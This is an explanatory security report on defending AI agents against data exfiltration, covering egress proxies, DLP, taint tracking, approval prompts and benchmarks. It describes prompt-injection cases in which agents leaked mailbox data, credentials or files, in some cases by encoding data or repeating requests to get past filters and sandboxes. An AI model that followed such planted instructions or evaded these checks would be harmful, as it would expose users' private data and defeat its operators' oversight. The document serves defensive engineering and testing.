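
When an agent posts a link on Telegram or Slack, the messaging company's server may fetch the page for a preview, which can leak data even if no one clicks the link.

The message itself passes through the agent's proxy if the agent uses the proxy to connect to the messaging service. If the proxy decrypts the message, a DLP scanner can check the links in its body before the message reaches the messaging company.

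Users can turn off Telegram previews by setting `linkPreview` to `false` in OpenClaw's configuration file, according to PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*. With previews off, the data no longer reached the outside server in PromptArmor's test. The user can still leak data by clicking the link, so an operator may also want to remove links to unknown sites from the agent's messages.

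PromptArmor says messaging companies should let developers control link previews, ideally for each chat or channel, and agent developers should use that control or offer it to their users. A setting for each channel would let a team keep previews in its ordinary conversations and turn them off where an agent posts. PromptArmor gives no severity score and reports no exploitation outside its tests.

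PromptArmor also runs a test site that records when a messaging app requests a preview and what data the request contained. Operators can use it to test their own combination of agent and app with harmless data. They should repeat the test for each app, because turning off previews in Telegram doesn't change how Slack handles them.

According to trackr.live, a terminal, code editor, log viewer or ticket system may also fetch links in an agent's output, as messaging apps do. Developers may overlook the risk of leaks through images and previews when their agent returns only plain text, since another program may later display that text and load the links.

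### ShadowLeak

When a provider hosts an agent, the provider's servers can both read the private data and send it out. ShadowLeak, an attack Radware published in September 2025, targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads sources and writes a report. Users can connect Deep Research to Gmail and other services.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a test with two emails in a mailbox, one containing an employee's name and address and the other containing hidden instructions from an attacker. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, the agent read both and put the employee's details in a web request to the attacker's server. The agent didn't ask the user for confirmation, and nothing about the request appeared on the screen.

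Only one of the three connections involved crossed the customer's network:

| Connection | Does it cross the customer's network? |
|---|---|
| User's browser to ChatGPT | yes |
| ChatGPT to Gmail | no |
| ChatGPT to the attacker's server | no |

A web gateway at the user's company could read the user's request and the finished report if it decrypted the traffic, but it never received the request that leaked the data. Security software on the user's computer and browser policies couldn't inspect that request either. The email provider's logs may record that ChatGPT read the mailbox, but not where the data went afterwards.

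OpenAI had some protections of its own. Deep Research refused Radware's early attempts, and requests to suspicious addresses often failed. The agent wouldn't put personal data in an address as plain text, but it would if it encoded the data first, so the part of the system that sends web requests received a meaningless-looking string. Radware says the final version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests but doesn't give the number of tests.

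ChatGPT's `url_safe` check covered only the chat display, and Radware found no comparable restriction on the pages that Deep Research could open. OpenAI's later public index covers requests to open pages.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw after Radware notified it. Radware's account includes no severity score and no information on whether anyone exploited the flaw.

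### What customers of a hosted agent can control

Radware suggests that companies remove invisible text and suspicious formatting from emails before an agent reads them. A company can do this on its own mail server, but Radware considers it much less effective against this kind of attack. Visible text can also contain instructions, as EchoLeak showed.

Radware prefers to monitor the agent's actions continuously and block those that don't fit the user's request. It sells protection for agents, so it has an interest in this advice. Customers can monitor a hosted agent's web requests only if the provider gives them a record, and can block those requests only if the provider lets them intervene before the agent acts.

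Customers can still avoid giving one agent access to both a mailbox and the web. With some providers, they can also route a hosted agent's traffic through their own firewall, as AWS allows with AgentCore Browser.

Closing the browser may not stop a hosted agent. Varonis found a flaw, which it named CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), in the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft Copilot, il bug CoSnitch svelato dall’assistente stesso* reports that Copilot itself sent the web request and sometimes kept working after the user had closed the tab. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 18 August 2026, and Varonis found no signs of real attacks.

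A provider also has to apply its checks to every request. According to trackr.live, Microsoft's leak check covered only the first web request in Reprompt, an earlier Varonis attack on the consumer version of Copilot, so repeating the request got it through. Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2026, about five months after Varonis reported it, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

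The software around a hosted agent may also send requests. In one of the ReLeak attacks, Copilot saved a file containing a link with private data to the user's OneDrive or SharePoint storage. Microsoft's background software requested the link one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, though the user hadn't opened the file. A check on Copilot's own web tool wouldn't have covered that request.

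In another ReLeak attack, code that Copilot ran in its sandbox sent data straight to an outside server. According to Pravda.ru, Microsoft had said in its documentation that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. The security company Rubrik found a different weakness in Copilot's code sandbox, which had no internet connection but ran on a machine that did, according to Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出*. Microsoft fixed that flaw (CVSS 8.8) in April 2026. Customers normally can't inspect this part of a provider's network, so they have to rely on the provider's description and on outside researchers.

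### Search tools and MCP servers

Even when an agent runs on its own network, the operator can miss the connections that its tools make. Gupta (2026) points out in *Your AI Agent Has an Unsupervised Internet Connection* that MCP servers are usually separate processes, often in their own containers or on other machines. If the firewall restricts only the agent's container, the agent can still call a tool with inputs it chooses, and the tool server can send that data anywhere its own network allows.

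Suppose an agent asks a remote MCP server to fetch a page about printers. The main part of its request might be:

```
POST https://tools.example.net/mcp

{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "fetch_page",
            "arguments": {"url": "https://docs.example.com/printers"}}}
```

The agent's proxy connects only to tools.example.net. The page's address is in the request body, so a domain allowlist and a URL scanner both miss it. The tool server then contacts docs.example.com from its own network, so the agent's proxy can't inspect that request or any redirect to another site.

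Who can restrict the tool server's traffic depends on where it runs:

| Location of the tool server | Does the agent's proxy handle calls to it? | Who can restrict its own connections? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's sandbox | usually not | the agent's operator, through the sandbox's existing firewall |
| Elsewhere on the operator's network | only if the operator routes them through it | the agent's operator, with a separate rule |
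| At another company | yes, if all outgoing traffic must use the proxy | that company |

An agent may start a tool server as a local program on the operator's own computer and exchange messages with it directly, without using the network. The proxy then has no record of the calls. If the server runs outside the sandbox, as locally registered MCP servers do with Docker Sandboxes, the sandbox's rules don't restrict the server's connections.

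Gupta recommends sending each tool server's traffic through the same proxy, blocking everything by default, and giving each server a much shorter list of permitted destinations than the agent has. A server built for one API should be able to contact only that API. For an agent that answers support requests, the operator might use these lists:

| Program | Permitted destinations |
|---|---|
| Agent | the model provider and the three tool servers |
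| Ticket tool | support.example.com |
| Wiki tool | wiki.example.com |
| Search tool | the search company's API |

The proxy has to identify which program makes each request, for example because each tool server has its own network address or proxy password. If all the programs share one identity, the proxy can only apply one combined list of allowed destinations, so the wiki tool can send data to the search company.

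Separate host lists don't stop the agent from copying text from the wiki into a search. The search company will receive that text even if no attacker can read it. A tool that fetches any address the agent supplies is riskier, because restricting it to one or two hosts would make it useless. The operator needs to scan the addresses in that tool's requests or deny the tool to agents that handle private data.

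Model providers also offer search and fetch tools that run on their own servers. The agent's proxy then handles only the call to the model, and the provider contacts the websites before returning its answer. An agent can therefore still read the web when its operator blocks all traffic except to the model provider. The operator has to restrict access in the tool's settings, such as the list of permitted domains in Anthropic's web fetch tool. If a provider offers no such setting, the operator can turn the tool off and run a fetch tool behind its own proxy.

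When another company runs the tool server, the operator can't install a proxy there. The operator can still decrypt the agent's calls to that server, scan their inputs, and restrict which of the server's tools the agent may use, but these checks don't show which websites the company contacts or whether it passes the data on.

Logs from several tool servers are useful only if an investigator can connect them. If the agent's software gives each task an identifier and the tool servers record it, the investigator can match a web request to the agent that caused it. Gupta suggests logging the destination, the decision, the matching rule and a hash of the body instead of the full body. An investigator can use the hash to check whether a known file was sent unmodified, but not to recover the contents of an unknown message.

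## How should the layers be combined and tested?

Every control described so far misses some leaks, so operators usually combine several. An additional control helps more when it catches leaks the others miss.

Suppose three content filters each miss 10% of leaks. If the misses are independent, a leak gets past all three one time in a thousand. If the filters all use the same pattern list, a key whose format isn't on the list gets past all of them, and the extra filters add almost nothing. The middle line below shows a case in between, where half of each filter's misses come from the shared list:

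```
Independent misses:       0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10      =   0.1%
Half the misses shared:   0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³   =   5.0%
All the misses shared:                               10%
```

Here 5% of leaks have a format that isn't on the filters' shared list. Each filter also independently misses 5.26% of the other leaks, for a total miss rate of 10%. Together the filters miss almost exactly 5%, and adding more filters with the same list would not bring that below 5%. Products from different companies can also have this problem if they copy their patterns from the same open-source project or if none of them opens ZIP files. A domain rule and a content scanner make a better pair because they check different things.

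When filters are layered, their false-alarm rates roughly add up. If three independent filters each wrongly block 0.1% of harmless requests, together they block about 0.3%. A task with 200 requests then has a 45% chance of at least one false block, compared with 18% for a single filter.

### The attacker's choice of channel

The numbers in this table are invented. Each is the share of leaks that a layer misses, and 100% means that the layer doesn't inspect the channel. The last column assumes that the layers miss leaks independently.

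| Channel | Domain rule | Content scan | Volume budget | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web request to an unlisted host | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% |
| DNS lookup | 5% | 100% | 40% | 2% |
| Comment in a permitted repository | 100% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Call to a remote tool server | 100% | 30% | 100% | 30% |

The average joint miss rate is about 10.5%, but an attacker who can choose the channel will use the tool server and succeed 30% of the time. A domain rule ten times as good wouldn't change that. If the operator cut the miss rate of the tool-call scan to 5%, the attacker would switch to repository comments and succeed 10% of the time.

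An attacker who can try all four channels in turn has a 38% chance of getting at least one leak out. If the operator ends the session at the first block, the attacker gets only one attempt, and the chance falls back to 30%. *We cannot simulate AI security research* describes a real case in which a firewall blocked one attempt to send data out, and the data then left in a comment on a permitted repository.

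Miss rates also depend on how hard the attacker tries. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while reading planted instructions. Fixed attack texts breached undefended agents in only a small minority of scenarios, but an attacker who adapted to the defences did much better. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.7 on another benchmark, where about 0.1% of single attacks succeeded, compared with 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Testing each attack only once can therefore greatly understate the miss rate.

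### A coding agent with three destinations

For example, a coding agent that fixes bugs in one private repository needs access to that repository, a model API and a package registry. It reads customers' bug reports, any of which could contain a prompt injection, and it can read source code that the company wants to keep private.

The operator first gives the sandbox a single route out, through the proxy. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers, the proxy also needs its own pod, a group of containers that share one network connection. *Per-Pod NetworkPolicy in Practice* (Waldrep, 2026) describes five agents that each shared a pod with a Pipelock proxy. Kubernetes applies network rules to whole pods, so the rule that gave the proxy internet access also gave it to the agent. Waldrep moved the proxies into separate pods and let each agent's pod connect only to its proxy. After this step,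 the agent cannot connect directly to websites, but it can still put data in DNS lookups or send it to any site through the proxy.

Removing the resolver from the sandbox closes the DNS channel if the proxy checks each host name before looking it up. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for agents on Kubernetes, instead lets agents use the cluster's own DNS service, which then needs a list of permitted names. Agents can still send requests through the proxy to any website.

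The operator now restricts the proxy to three destinations, and restricts what the agent may do at each one:

```
Model API          only the endpoint for model calls
                   only with the company's key
                   no web search or fetch on the provider's servers
Package registry   internal mirror, downloads only
Repository         our-company/app only
                   only with a token for that repository
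Anything else      refuse before the DNS lookup
```

The rule about the company's key comes from an attack reported to Anthropic on Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and an API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy had checked only the destination, `api.anthropic.com`, which Cowork needs to reach. Anthropic added a second proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that accepts only requests with that machine's session token and blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch a page. The check has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

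*Egress Control for AI Agents* recommends allowing access to the package registry only while the operator builds the environment. An internal mirror is a compromise for agents that have to install packages during a task. The mirror should hold already approved packages, since fetching a missing one on demand would pass the agent's request on to the public registry.

The repository is the main remaining channel. The agent can write anything in a commit, a branch name or a comment, and everyone with access to the repository can read it. A push may also start an automatic build, which runs the agent's code on a build server with its own network access and perhaps its own secrets. The operator has to put that server behind the same kind of proxy or have someone approve each build.

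Content checks come next. Git compresses the files in a push, so a scanner that reads only the HTTP body won't recognise a key in them. The operator can have the agent push to an intermediate server, which unpacks the commits, scans the changes and forwards them if they pass. Comments are easier to check because the proxy can decode the JSON and read the text. These checks can find known keys and copied documents, but they miss reworded information and secrets split into small pieces.

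### Budgets across requests

A budget limits how much data the agent can send over a whole task, however harmless each request looks. If fixing a bug normally means sending 60 kB to the repository, the operator might allow 300 kB. That limit stops the agent from copying out a 5 MB database, but the agent could still send 6,000 keys of 50 characters each. *Egress Control for AI Agents* also suggests watching for sudden changes, such as a tool call that grows from its usual 200 characters to 200 kB.

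One budget should cover all the agent's destinations, or an attacker can use up each destination's allowance in turn. The model API has to be an exception, because any call to it may include large amounts of source code. The operator also has to decide when the budget resets. If every bug report starts a new task with a new budget, anyone who can file bug reports can reset the budget, so a weekly limit for the whole repository is also useful.

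To detect fragmented exfiltration, the proxy can join the text of recent requests and search it as a whole. This works if the fragments are in order with nothing between them, but it can fail if ordinary text separates them or each one is encoded differently. The proxy needs to track the session anyway to count blocked requests. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, goes back to asking the user after its classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

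Some systems compare an agent's actions with its past behaviour. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a literature review, describes one called Agent-Sentry, which learns normal sequences of actions from earlier runs. It reportedly stopped 94.3% of otherwise successful injections on two benchmarks and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. At that rate, it would block about one harmless run in 20, which would be a lot for an agent that works all day.

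Even with budgets and comparisons, a short secret in an ordinary-looking comment can still get out.

### Logs and failures

Logs can shorten the time before someone notices a leak, but they don't close that channel. The proxy should write them, because an attacker who controls the agent may also influence the agent's own records. Pipelock signs its records with a key the agent doesn't have. Its developer acknowledges that this doesn't prove the operator is honest, since the operator holds the key, and that the records don't cover traffic outside the proxy. Even a complete log may look normal after a successful attack. Anthropic points out that the log will show only an authorised API call, which is why the company prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them.

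If a check fails to run, the proxy should refuse the request. A proxy crash blocks requests automatically because the proxy is the agent's only route out. Ensuring refusal is harder when the proxy keeps running but the scanner behind it times out or the log disk fills up. Pipelock has a setting that requires a record for every request it allows.

A proxy can also keep using old rules after they have been changed. During Waldrep's migration, several rule changes reached Kubernetes but not the running proxies because of how some configuration files were mounted, so he had to restart the pods. Those changes only added exceptions, but a new blocking rule would also have failed to take effect.

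Refusing requests on failure makes the agent less available. If the proxy, the scanner, the log and the credential store each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all four are working at the same time 99.6% of the time. The agent is offline for about 35 hours a year, compared with nine for one component. That is usually acceptable for a coding agent. A short secret can still leak in an ordinary-looking comment, so the operator also needs protections that don't depend on recognising the secret.

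### Keeping secrets and tools apart

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) argues that DLP isn't designed for a hijacked agent that sends data through a legitimate encrypted API. In that case, whether the agent should have made the request matters more than whether the data matches a pattern.

The simplest measure is to keep secrets where the agent can't read them. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare company that found 12 API keys in a shell startup file during an audit of its agents. The company moved credentials to a separate container, which adds them to outgoing requests. Each kind of agent also has its own short list of allowed destinations. The list for security audit agents includes Google's cloud metadata service, which can issue credentials, so those agents may still be able to get credentials despite the separation.

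In a February 2026 test at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded a colleague to run a prompt that looked like routine setup work but also told Claude to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's model-level defences check for actions the user didn't intend, and here the instructions came from the user. A sandbox without access to the credentials file, or a proxy that blocked the server, would still have stopped the leak.

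A coding agent needs to read source code, so the operator can't keep everything away from it. But the operator can split other work between an agent that reads private data without network access and one that has network access but no private data. For example, the first agent could examine customers' crash logs and give the coding agent only an error code from a list of 200. Each code conveys at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, so the coding agent can learn very little about any customer. This limit holds only if the first agent can't add free-text comments.

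The separation also has to work in the other direction, so an agent should treat reports it receives from other agents as untrusted. Anthropic warns that a system may trust a report from one of its own agents more than a web page, even though the agent may have copied the report from that page.

### Taint tracking

Taint tracking attaches labels to data and follows them to the point where the agent tries to send something. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system from Microsoft called FIDES that works this way. One label records who may read the data, and another records whether the data came from a trusted source. When the agent combines several pieces of data, FIDES keeps only the readers who may read all of them:

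```
Project plan:         {Ana, Ben, Carl}
Salary table:         {Ben, Dee}
Summary of both:      {Ana, Ben, Carl} ∩ {Ben, Dee} = {Ben}
```

The agent may email this summary to Ben but not to Ana. FIDES doesn't need to recognise a salary in the text, so rewording or encoding the salary makes no difference. FIDES handles trust similarly. If the agent reads an email from a stranger, everything the model produces afterwards counts as untrusted, and FIDES can block the agent from emailing an outside address.

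Applying this rule strictly would soon leave the agent unable to do anything, because most tasks involve some untrusted text. FIDES therefore stores such text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can specify where the text should go without reading it. If the next step depends on the contents, a second model with no tools reads the variable and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

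With suitable policies, FIDES stopped all the prompt injections in AgentDojo. Without the policy checks, practical attacks got through, so hiding text in variables wasn't enough alone. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, it completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent.

*SPA* (2026) reports a much higher cost for a system that plans its tool calls before carrying them out:

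| SPA on AgentDojo | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Planning first, no labels | 4 of 949 | 53.0% |
| Planning first, with labels | 0 of 949 | 29.0% |

The labels stopped the last four attacks, all in banking tasks, but the agent completed 45% fewer tasks. Most of the rejected plans would have used untrusted data in a sensitive part of a tool call, which the labels block even if the data is harmless. Someone using this system for banking might accept the drop in completed tasks, but few people would for ordinary office work.

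How many tasks an agent can still complete depends largely on what happens after a block. *APPA* (2026) describes an agent that gets a plan for a permitted alternative when the system blocks an action. On a benchmark of office work, the agent completed only 35.0% of tasks without these plans. No attack succeeded with or without the plans. At least 30% of the attacks succeeded against test agents without the restrictions, which is good evidence that the attacks could work.

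Taint tracking also has limits. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trustworthy, so the trust label wouldn't have stopped the instructions in Anthropic's test, though a label on the credentials could have. Their guarantee covers data that the agent copies into a tool call, but not everything an observer can infer from the agent's choice of action, such as which of 36 pages it opens. A single shell command can also read many files and contact a server, so the system has to give each command the strictest label or leave the restriction to the network.

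### Human approval

An operator can require a person to approve risky requests, but people get tired of approving them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and its more recent *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate isn't necessarily a bad sign.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic's totals imply these results for the testers and its own classifier:

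| Who blocked the command | Commands |
|---|---|
| Tester and classifier | 137 |
| Classifier only | 800 |
| Tester only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The classifier blocked 89% of the commands and the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's.

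Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. The study also covered dangerous commands in general, not just exfiltration. Still, the drop over a session suggests that asking more often makes each answer less reliable.

Human approval seems to work better when people make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. A sandbox that lets the agent work freely within limits reduced permission prompts by 84%. In the coding deployment, the operator could require approval only when the agent needs a new destination or wants to publish something. The proxy should write the approval request and include the destination, the account and the data, because an agent under prompt injection may describe a leak as routine work.

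### The agent-egress-bench tests

Most benchmarks for agent security test whether the model resists an attack. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* found only one paper on network egress control. In March 2026, Waldrep announced a benchmark for the controls themselves in *We built a test corpus for AI agent egress security tools*. A runner program feeds each test case to the security tool and records whether the tool blocks it.

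The first version of agent-egress-bench had 72 cases in eight categories, 56 of them attacks and 16 harmless. They covered secrets in URLs, bodies, headers and tool calls, as well as prompt injections in web pages and tool descriptions. By May there were 151 cases in 17 categories, including 37 harmless ones. In *I published my benchmark scores. Your turn*, Waldrep explains four measures. Containment is the share of attacks that the tool blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks. Detection measures whether the tool identifies the kind of attack, and evidence measures whether it produces a record that another program can read.

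Waldrep also develops Pipelock, which was the only tool with published scores in May. Pipelock's documentation from October 2026 mentions no results for any other tool. These are the scores for version 2.1.2, which is much older than the current 3.7.0:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Containment, applicable cases | 96.2% |
| Containment, full set | 89.4% |
| Containment, request bodies | 50% |
| Containment, headers | 80% |
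| False positive rate | 0% |

Applicable cases are those that the tool claims to support. Waldrep excluded nine because they needed a DNS rebinding test setup that was impractical to automate. Scoring only applicable cases is fair to specialised tools, but a URL-only scanner could score 100% without checking bodies at all, so buyers should compare scores for the full set.

Pipelock's overall miss rate of 3.8% is also far lower than its miss rate on the weakest channel. It missed half of the request-body attacks because it didn't fully decode secrets with two layers of encoding. An attacker who knew this would use that method, and Pipelock would then miss at least half of the attacks. Waldrep deserves credit for publishing the gap, but his figures don't quite add up. He describes five misses, which in a set of at most 114 attacks would give a containment score of no more than 95.6%.

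A false positive rate of zero means little when measured on only 37 harmless cases. A scanner that wrongly blocked 7% of such requests would still have about a 7% chance of allowing all 37. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless requests with no false blocks.

### Testing a whole deployment

Operators also need to test the complete system, because a good benchmark score doesn't show that they have installed the tool correctly. Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) describes a useful test that runs one agent in a virtual machine with no egress filter, another with an egress filter and no virtual machine, and a third with both. A server standing in for the attacker logs every POST request it receives, as in the *Silent Egress* experiment. Testing the layers separately shows which one stopped an attack and whether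 the other would have.

An operator can do the same for each channel with fake secrets and their own server. The tests should include direct connections that ignore the proxy settings and any domains that are exempt from the proxy. Waldrep ran all of these checks on the first of his five agents but only some on the other four, reasoning that the setup was the same. He later wrote that next time he would run all of them on every agent, because one deployment can have a mistake that the others don't.

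*The Same Zero* (2026) argues that two defences can both have an attack success rate of zero yet provide opposite guarantees. A keyword filter may have stopped every attack in the test only because each one used a word on its list, while a rule that removes the agent's access to a tool also stops attacks that nobody has thought of. When a test finds no leaks, the record should therefore include how many times the agent tried to send data and which control stopped each attempt.

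Testing with attacks that the developers haven't used for tuning gives a fairer result. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack its classifier, improved it, and then had Apollo test it again with attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. An operator who changes a rule should therefore rerun the old tests along with the new ones.
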